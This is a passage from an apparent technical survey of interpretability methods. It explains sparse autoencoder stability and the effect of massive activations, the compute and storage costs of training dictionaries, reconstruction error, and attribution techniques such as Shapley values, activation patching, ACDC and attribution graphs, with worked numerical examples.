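Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in seven of ten models the dictionary entries that matter most to the model were less stable than the dictionary as a whole, although one would expect them to be the most stable. They ranked entries by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each entry to zero. In five of the models, only 5–11% of the top 50 entries recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary.

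They traced this to massive activations, extremely large values that language models produce in a few neurons at a few positions, often the first token of a text. These values are so large that a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations. Delisle and Tan mostly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries on each input and do not penalise their strength. Such an autoencoder can reproduce the dominant direction in many equally good ways.

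Suppose the component along that direction has size 10. One entry pointing the same way reproduces it with a strength of 10. Two entries tilted 60° to either side, each with a strength of 10, also reproduce it, because each contributes 5 along the direction and 8.7 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. Another run may tilt its entries differently, so that the two runs share none of them. If the analyst disables one tilted entry, the model's predictions get worse and the entry looks important, mostly because the other entry's sideways part no longer cancels.

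The tilted pair has a total strength of 20, so a penalty on strength should favour the single aligned entry. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and reconstruction error barely changed. Paulo and Belrose had also found that autoencoders with a strength penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy was to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 entries from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding entries partly aligned with that direction from the ranking, without changing the dictionary, worked about as well. But across the whole dictionary, sharing stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the entries that look most important are unstable, but not why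 about a third or more of the dictionary fails to recur.

They can also make a dictionary look more complete than it is. One dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in the Qwen model, so an analyst has to measure the effect of this step for each model.

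The ranking also depended on the baseline. The table shows the percentage of top-50 entries that recurred in another run when Delisle and Tan replaced an entry's strength with different values.

| Replacement value | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.5 | 6.0 | 39.5 |
| A random past value of that entry, including zeros | 4.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| A random positive past value, only where the entry is active | 83.0 | 27.5 | 96.5 |

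With the last rule, most of the apparent instability disappears for GPT-2 and Llama but not for Pythia. An analyst who reports that a model's most important features are unstable needs to say which replacement they used to rank the features.

### A procedure for choosing inputs

Suppose a dictionary entry for a hospital's chatbot seems to stand for drug dosages. The analyst should first run it on several different kinds of text, such as medical leaflets, news, fiction and computer code, and read the top examples from each corpus separately, because all ten top examples from a pooled set may come from the same corpus. The analyst can also mix in top examples for random directions, without telling the annotators which are which, to measure how often they find a pattern anyway. Comparing corpora can reveal that a label holds in only one kind of text, but it can't reveal a response to something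 absent from every corpus, such as a backdoor's trigger phrase. Corpora may also share a gap. Biderman and colleagues point out that most research on "language models" concerns English-centred ones, and cite a rule that studies should name the languages they cover.

At least one corpus should resemble the text the model will process in use. For the chatbot, that means patients' messages in the product's format, including spelling mistakes. Comparing reconstruction error on these messages with the error on general text can show that a dictionary fits the hospital's text poorly. The average error can be low even when the dictionary fails on rare messages, such as those about an overdose, so the analyst should test these separately. If the developer or the hospital refuses to share patients' messages, analysts usually substitute invented ones, which may be tidier than real ones.

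Training the dictionary with at least two seeds roughly doubles the cost of training but catches entries that are accidents of one run. This filter is weak on its own, because an entry that appears in half of all runs has a 50% chance of appearing in the second dictionary and a 12.5% chance of appearing in all of three further ones. Agreement between seeds also cannot reveal a bias in the text, since every run used the same text. Some unmatched entries describe real patterns that the other run divided differently, so the analyst should not discard them all. Published dictionaries may not offer a second seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.

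Finally, the analyst should write down what the label predicts and test those predictions on inputs that differ from the ones that suggested the label. If the entry stands for dosages, it should be active on a vet's instructions for a dog and on a Spanish prescription, but not on the quantities in a recipe. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* to features for whether a question is answerable, using a range of datasets, including some they built themselves. A failed prediction shows that the label is too broad or too narrow. A successful one supports the label only for the kinds of change the analyst tried, and does not show that the chatbot uses the entry when it answers a patient.

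## Collecting activations and training a dictionary of features

After choosing the text, the analyst runs the model on it, saves the activations and trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features in them. These steps involve no human interpretation, so they mostly require computing and storage. The example figures below are for 1.28 billion tokens of text and one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion weights.

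### Recording the activations

The analyst first decides where in the model to record activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) records them at three places in each layer of Google's Gemma 2 models: the output of the attention heads, the output of the block of ordinary neurons that follows them, and the residual stream.

At one layer, Llama's residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, that is 8,192 bytes per token, so storing the activations for 1.28 billion tokens takes about 10.5 terabytes. The text itself, stored as four-byte token IDs, would take about 5 gigabytes. A single run through the model produces the activations at every layer, but saving them at all three places in all 32 layers would take about 1,000 terabytes.

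Running the model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Processing the whole text takes about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 14 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. An analyst who needs activations only from a middle layer can stop the run there and save about half of the computation.

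The activations then need some preparation. Lieberum and colleagues left out activations from tokens that only mark the start or end of a text or fill empty space. They shuffled the rest in groups of about a million, so that each training batch mixed many documents, and rescaled them so that the same training settings would suit different layers. Alibaba's Qwen team also left out extremely large activations when preparing data for the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

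### Fitting the dictionary

The sum of dictionary entries given earlier is the SAE's decoder. Its encoder calculates the strengths in that sum:

$$\mathbf{s} = \sigma(W\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{c})$$

Here $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most strengths to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $\mathbf{c}$ and the decoder to reduce the loss.

The loss given earlier, $\lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j s_j$, makes the SAE underestimate strengths. If one entry should have a strength of 10, training minimises $(10 - s)^2 + \lambda s$, which is lowest at $s = 10 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, the entry gets a strength of 9.

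Gemma Scope avoids this with a rule called JumpReLU, which sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that entry. The loss then penalises only the number of active entries, $\lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert_0$:

$$\lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert_0$$

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of entries active for each token and so need no sparsity penalty. They acknowledge that using the same number for every token is probably not ideal.

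Each entry for the Llama layer has 4,096 weights in the encoder and 4,096 in the decoder. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token because it requires calculating gradients as well as the reconstruction.

| Entries in the dictionary | Weights in the SAE | Operations per token to run Llama | Operations per token to train the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.13 billion | 16 billion | 0.8 billion |
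| 131,072 | 1.1 billion | 16 billion | 6.4 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 8.6 billion | 16 billion | 52 billion |

When the dictionary is small, running the model takes much more compute than training the dictionary. The two take equal compute at about 325,000 entries, and an SAE with a million entries has more weights than Llama. These compute estimates assume that the program multiplies every number, including the zeros. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips most of the zeros, which in theory reduces the compute for training by up to a factor of six.

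Some of this computation may be wasted because entries can die, or stop being active on any input. Gao and colleagues counted an entry as dead if it had not been active in 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of entries died when the researchers did nothing to prevent it. In their largest dictionary, they kept this to 7%, partly by adding a second loss that trains dead entries to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The second loss added about 10% to the computation.

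Reading the activations from disk can also take longer than the arithmetic. When Lieberum and colleagues trained a dictionary of 131,000 entries for Gemma 2 9B, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, a run of 8 billion tokens takes about a day. The disks had to supply more than a gigabyte per second to keep up, so the team built servers that fed the same data to several training jobs at once.

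### Storing activations or generating them again

An analyst can either store the activations or run the model again for each new dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them once more, and expected this to hold in general.

Storing activations may not be cheaper than regenerating them for an analyst who rents both storage and computing. At the $20 per terabyte per month assumed earlier for checkpoints, storing 10.5 terabytes for a month costs about $210. Generating the activations takes 14 GPU-hours, which costs about $43 at an assumed $3 an hour. At those prices, storage saves money only if the analyst trains at least six dictionaries that month, one after another. Lieberum and colleagues did retrain often to try different settings, but they accept that generating activations as needed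 is better when disk space is limited or the settings are known in advance.

### How many activations a dictionary needs

The choice matters much less if a small store of activations is enough. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested this by training 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one for each combination of four dictionary sizes, three training lengths (up to 1.28 billion tokens) and eight amounts of stored data, from 1/128 of the training length to all of it. When the store was smaller than the training length, training reused the activations, so a run of 1.28 billion tokens might use 40 million activations 32 times each.

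The score was the share of variance that the SAE explained on a million tokens outside its training data. It rose quickly as the store grew, then levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues defined the start of this plateau as the smallest store that scored within half a percentage point of the best result. The table shows where the plateau began in the longest runs.

| Entries | Best variance explained | Activations needed | Storage | Saving |
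|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | 20 million | 0.16 TB | 64 times |
| 32,000 | 68.1% | 40 million | 0.33 TB | 32 times |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 80 million | 0.66 TB | 16 times |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 160 million | 1.31 TB | 8 times |

The plateau also appeared at two other layers, in three Qwen models and with other kinds of text, although mathematical text needed twice as many activations as Python code.

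Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a formula for the value of repetition. If training uses $U$ different activations and repeats each one $R$ times after the first pass, the equivalent number of fresh activations is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right],$$

where $R^*$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. A single value of 13.7 fits all the dictionary sizes fairly well. With that value, 40 million activations used 32 times are worth about 530 million fresh ones. The fit improved when $R^*$ could fall as the dictionary grew, which suggests that larger dictionaries benefit from fewer repetitions.

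A small store saves less computation than storage, because the SAE still has to train for the full length. It would reduce total computation about 16-fold for the smallest dictionary but only 2.7-fold for the largest, based on the compute figures above. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

They also trained only one SAE per setting. The saving depends on how much loss of quality the analyst accepts. In the 640-million-token runs, halving the permitted loss reduced the saving for the largest dictionary from eightfold to fourfold. The dictionaries were also scored on how well a language model could describe their entries. For two of the three sizes tested, this score did not come close to its best until 160 million activations were used, though the differences were small.

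A bigger concern is that a small store may contain no examples of a rare feature. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the stored activations are independent samples, the probability that it is missing from all $U$ of them is

$$(1 - p)^U \approx e^{-pU}.$$

A store of 40 million activations has about a 2% chance of containing no examples of a feature that is active on one token in 10 million. For a feature active on one token in 100 million, the chance is 67%. Training on the store repeatedly doesn't help, because the SAE cannot learn a feature that has no examples in it. The full 1.28 billion tokens would contain about 13 examples of the rarer feature, on average.

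Koriagin and colleagues warn that real activations are correlated, so the formula does not guarantee that a given number of samples is enough. The chance of missing a feature may be much higher than the formula gives. Suppose the one-in-10-million feature concerns a rare disease and is active on 20 tokens in every document where it appears. A store of 40 million tokens would contain an average of 0.2 such documents and would have about an 82% chance of containing none.

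The plateau would not reveal this problem, because a feature that rare has almost no effect on the average score. Koriagin and colleagues' rule is therefore useful for building a general dictionary, but an analyst studying how a hospital chatbot responds to overdoses should add text about overdoses to the store.

### What large projects have cost and covered

The largest dictionaries come from companies studying single layers of their own models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained dictionaries with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to the online summary *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million entries were still active.

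OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million entries and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues split it into 512 parts for training because of its size, and they lacked the computing power to train it until it stopped improving. OpenAI later trained a smaller dictionary on more data for GPT-4o. That dictionary, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), has 2.1 million entries and was trained on 136 billion tokens, or about 65,000 tokens per entry, compared with 2,500 for the GPT-4 dictionary.

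Other projects have published smaller dictionaries for many layers of open-weight models.

| Release | Models | Where it has dictionaries | Entries per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights | Three places in every layer of the two smaller models; three layers of the largest | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, with 270 million to 27 billion weights | Three places in every layer | 16,000 to 1 million |
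| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with up to 35 billion weights | The residual stream in every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights | Three places in every layer of the two smaller models; nine layers of the largest | 16,000 and 65,000 for the smallest model |

Lieberum and colleagues trained each Gemma Scope dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of activations. The project used more than 20% of the computing that trained GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that it also used about 15% of the computing that trained Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study. The project publicly released more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active entries.

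Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, needed about 110,000 terabytes of storage, according to Google DeepMind (2025). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also trained dictionaries that cover several layers at once, because a model may spread one feature across layers. The number of weights in such a dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers. The team trained dictionaries covering four layers for all five model sizes. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which cover every layer and help analysts trace circuits, only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights.

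*Qwen-Scope* describes its training without giving figures for tokens, computing or storage. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs for the Qwen3-Instruct dictionaries, a much smaller set-up than Google's.

For these models, published dictionaries remove most of the cost barrier, because the analyst can download a dictionary instead of training one. The analyst then has to accept the text and random seed used to train it, although Gemma Scope 2 includes versions of some dictionaries trained with other seeds.

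### What reconstruction error leaves out

A dictionary describes only the part of the activations that it can reconstruct. The usual measure of the rest is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Delisle and Tan measured it for two Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 entries each, trained on layer 6 of the smallest Gemma 2 model. One left 23% of the variance unexplained with an average of 38 active entries, and the other left 19% unexplained with an average of 76.

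Unexplained variance does not measure how much the missing part matters to the model. To test that, an analyst replaces the activations with their reconstruction while the model is running and measures how much worse it predicts the next token. In Lieberum and colleagues' tests, similar fractions of unexplained variance worsened predictions more in the residual stream than elsewhere. They suggest this is because later layers receive everything through the residual stream, while a single block of neurons contributes only a small part of it.

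The result of this test depends heavily on the baseline. Researchers had often used the model's loss after setting the activations to zero. By that standard, OpenAI's 16-million-entry dictionary recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But Gao and colleagues point out that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If a model's loss rises from 2 to 12 when its activations are set to zero, recovering 98.2% of the difference still leaves a loss of 2.18.

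They instead asked how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. When GPT-4 ran on the dictionary's reconstruction, its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The dictionary therefore missed much of what separates GPT-4 from a model trained with much less compute, and an analyst might be particularly interested in those abilities. This does not mean that it missed 90% of what GPT-4 had learned, because late in training even a small improvement takes a lot of compute.

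Larger dictionaries reduce the error but probably cannot eliminate it. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula for the fraction of variance unexplained in GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of entries and $k$ is the number active at once:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The second term does not contain $n$, so adding entries cannot reduce it. The formula gives the following values.

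| Entries | Unexplained with 32 active | Unexplained with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

Koriagin and colleagues fitted a different formula to Llama and found a similar limit. With an average of 32 active entries, their best dictionary explained 72% of the variance, and their formula predicts a maximum of 76% regardless of the dictionary's size or the amount of training data. Both limits are extrapolations from SAEs of the current design, so a different design might do better. Reaching a given error is also more expensive for larger models. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to achieve the same error.

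More entries can even make a dictionary worse. For attention outputs in the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, He and colleagues found that dictionaries with 65,000 entries preserved the model's performance less consistently than those with 16,000. They suggest that the larger dictionaries split stable features into less consistent fragments.

Nobody knows exactly what the unexplained part contains. Some of it is probably features that a larger dictionary would find. Gao and colleagues suggest that the rest may include noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions cannot represent. McDougall and colleagues' list of the field's open problems includes how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

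A perfect reconstruction would not prove that the dictionary had found the right features either. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with two neurons and three features, whose strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Only the first feature affects the first neuron, while the other two push the second neuron in opposite directions, so the activations are 0.5 and $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$. An SAE with the correct three directions outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reproduce both activations exactly, but the second feature, which is actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

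Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE may not recover the true features in general, but does when features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. Their proof concerns a simplified SAE with no penalty term, and it assumes that the model's activations really are sums of separate features. Gao and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which an unlimited dictionary has a separate entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly using a single entry, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model organises information.

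## Explaining a single output: attribution, patching and circuit tracing

A dictionary lists features that a model may represent, but not which of them produced a particular answer or which parts of the input mattered. An analyst who can only query the model can still measure how much each part of the input contributed. With the weights, the analyst can also find which internal parts were involved and, with more effort, how they worked together.

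### Sharing an output among the inputs

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on 20 facts. The simplest test removes one fact at a time. But if the facts include both monthly and annual income, removing either may change nothing, and income will seem not to matter. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players, averages an input's effect over every possible set of the other inputs:

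$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it receives the inputs in $S$ and baseline values for the rest. The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering, the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$ and all the others come after it.

The toy network $y = 3\max(0,\, 2a - b) + 1$ has only two inputs, so its Shapley values are easy to calculate. With $a = 3$, $b = 1$ and baselines of 0, the output is 1 with neither input, 19 with $a$ alone, 1 with $b$ alone and 16 with both. Adding $a$ raises the output by 18 if it comes first and by 15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 16.5. Adding $b$ changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by −3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −1.5. Shapley values always add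 up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, which is 15 here.

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the inputs, and $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets. With the lender's 20 facts, explaining one applicant's score takes 1,048,576 runs, or about 17 minutes at 1,000 runs per second. With 50 facts, it would take about 36,000 years at the same speed.

Analysts therefore usually sample. A program adds the inputs one at a time in random order, records how much each changes the output, and averages the results over many orderings. A thousand orderings of 20 inputs take about 19,000 runs, because each ordering passes through 19 subsets between the empty set and the full one. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

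Shapley values can be computed exactly for decision trees without evaluating every subset of the model's inputs. A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, so the analyst can compute Shapley values for each leaf separately and add them. Whether an applicant reaches a particular leaf depends only on the inputs tested along the path to it. In a tree six levels deep, that is at most six inputs and 64 subsets, however many inputs the model has. TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, counts these subsets by size instead of listing them, so the work for each leaf grows roughly with the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each, this takes about 230,000 small steps. The analyst needs access to the trees themselves, not just their outputs.

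Shapley values can mislead when inputs are related. Keeping some inputs and replacing others can create cases unlike anything in the training data, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Shapley values also describe only the inputs, so they can't show how the model combined them.

### Copying activations between prompts

Activation patching tests a model's internal parts by copying activations from one run into another. In an example from Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the analyst runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves its activations. The analyst then runs the model on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to determine the city.

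Most patches have a partial effect, so analysts usually measure the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. If Paris leads Rome by 4 on the clean prompt, trails it by 4 on the corrupted one and leads by 2 after the patch, the patch has restored $(2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 75\%$ of the difference.

A small language model might have 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For a 50-token prompt, patching each head at each position takes $12 \times 12 \times 50 = 7{,}200$ runs. At 20 milliseconds a run, this would take less than two and a half minutes. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads would need 5.12 million runs for a 1,000-token prompt, and each run would take much longer.

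Unlike a probe, these runs provide causal evidence. Causal tracing, one version of patching, identified blocks of neurons in the middle layers of GPT models as the main place where the models recall facts. But patching can only find components that treat the two prompts differently. A head that detects that the answer should be a city does the same thing in both runs, so patching it has no effect.

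Components can also back each other up. If two heads each supply the answer, disabling either one changes little, and both look unimportant. Disabling them together could reveal this, but testing every pair of the 7,200 activations would take about 26 million runs. Results also depend on the choice of replacement activation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found measures of a circuit's accuracy to be highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how the analyst disables components.

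### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching replaces the 7,200 runs with an estimate. If $f$ is the difference between the scores for Paris and Rome, the effect of changing an activation from its corrupted value to its clean value is approximately

$$\Delta f \approx (\mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} f,$$

where the gradient comes from the corrupted run. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The remaining work is one short multiplication for each head and position.

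The formula assumes that the output changes at a constant rate throughout the patch, which isn't true when a neuron switches on or off. In the toy network, suppose that patching changes $a$ from 1 to 3 while $b$ stays at 4. The output rises from 1 to 7, but the estimated effect is zero because the neuron is off at $a = 1$ and the gradient there is zero. Estimating in the other direction, from $a = 3$ to $a = 1$, gives a fall of 12, twice the actual fall.

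Attention causes a similar problem when a head attends almost entirely to one token. If there are two tokens and one scores 7 points higher, that token gets 99.9% of the attention. A patch that makes the scores equal lowers its share to 50%, but the linear estimate of the drop is only 0.6 percentage points, because the softmax curve is almost flat at the original scores.

Calculating gradients at several points between the two activations reduces these errors and still takes far fewer runs than patching every component. An analyst can also use the estimates to choose perhaps 100 components to patch. That will catch components whose estimates are too high but not important ones that scored low, so it is worth patching a random sample of the low-scoring components as well.

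### Searching for a whole circuit

Patching scores individual components, whereas a circuit also includes the connections between them. ACDC, an algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for these connections automatically. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and whose edges carry each node's output to later nodes.

ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the value on one edge at a time with its value from the corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. ACDC kept 68 of them for a task in which the model has to complete a span of years with a later year, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

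ACDC's result depends on the threshold and the order in which it tests edges. If either of two heads can do the same job, ACDC may remove the first one it tests and keep the other, so the analyst finds only half of the mechanism. Later methods need fewer runs. Some apply attribution patching to edges, while others use gradients to learn which parts of the model to switch off. They don't guarantee the smallest circuit, which is provably hard to find in general.

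Ameisen and colleagues point out that many of these methods isolate the important components without explaining what those components do. An analyst with a list of 68 edges between attention heads still has to work out what information each edge carries.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to make the components easier to interpret. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a block of neurons from its input. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the neuron blocks from that layer onwards. They then built a replacement model by substituting these features for the neurons and keeping the original attention heads.

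A replacement model with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original 18-layer research model on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

To study one prompt, the analyst adds error terms equal to the difference between the two models' activations and fixes the attention patterns at their values in the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

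The attribution graph of that run has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of $s$ multiplied by the strength of the connection. With attention fixed, the values of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. About 100 features are active for each token, so a 50-token prompt has around 5,000 active features. A full graph needs roughly one backward pass for each active feature and may have millions of edges.

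A pruning algorithm then removes the less influential parts. It ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose a "Dallas" feature supplies 0.6 of the input to a "Texas" feature, which supplies 0.5 of the input to the output "Austin". If "Dallas" also supplies 0.1 of the input to "Austin" directly, its total influence on "Austin" is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4$. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500. The analyst then groups related features among those that remain into supernodes by hand.

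*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to identify Texas and then its capital, and also to use a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The paper tested this in the original model by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because the graph describes the replacement model.

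Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trained reader could see the main mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours, with more time needed for validation. Anthropic estimates a few hours for prompts with only tens of words. If the failures take as long to read as the successes, each satisfying explanation takes four to eight hours before validation. The researchers judged which explanations were satisfying, and even those captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

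The method's most serious gap is that it does not explain attention patterns. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally", the kind of completion that induction heads produce. The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it cannot show why the model attended to that word, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

Error terms can also hide the mechanism. When someone disguised a request for malware by scrambling its capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their suppression explains the answer.

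Even a readable graph may describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the estimated influence of one feature on another and the effect of disabling the first feature in the original model. The estimates are useful for choosing experiments, but when the same change was made to the original model and to the replacement model used to build the graph, their responses diverged further with each layer.

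Someone has to train the transcoder before drawing any graphs. This would take an estimated 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making the graphs on open-weight models, so for anyone who can use a published transcoder, most of the remaining work is reading the graphs.

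### Automating the reading

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini to group features. GPT-5 mini writes a description of each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about $0.05 for a graph pruned to 40–80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585.

Patel and colleagues tested the program on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using Gemma 2 2B. It found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. This test is easier than it sounds, because GPT-5 mini was also given the question and could infer from it that Texas should appear. They therefore intervened on the supernodes. Suppressing them made the correct answer less likely and doubling their strength made it more likely, so the supernodes did contain features that affected the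 answer.

They also searched for mechanisms that nobody had asked about. The program annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, and another language model picked 10 for people to read. Two of those were interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river. At $0.05 a graph, the annotation would cost about $50, whereas a person taking one to two hours per graph would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours. But nobody knows how many of the other 990 graphs were interesting. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

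That program ignores where features are in the model and how they affect one another. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this information. It describes each neuron by how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each possible output, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. It works with the model's own neurons, so the analyst doesn't have to train a transcoder.

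Language models then write and score a label for each group. The score is the correlation between the group's actual effects and those that a second model predicts from the label. For the capitals task in Llama 3.1 8B, automatic labels for what activates a group averaged 0.774, and human labels averaged 0.779. For the group's effect on the output, automatic labels averaged 0.812 and human labels 0.648. ADAG keeps the best-scoring of several candidate labels, which may explain some of that advantage. The analyst still has to choose the number of groups.

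### Long reasoning traces

An attribution graph explains one token, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100. At that rate, making a graph for every token of a 5,000-token trace would take 69 days on one GPU, not including the time needed to read the graphs.

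Researchers have reduced the number of graphs they build. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each reasoning step to check whether the step is sound. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits only at selected tokens and builds one graph for each sentence to find written reasoning that does not match the model's computation. Both methods use less compute because they leave most tokens unexplained.

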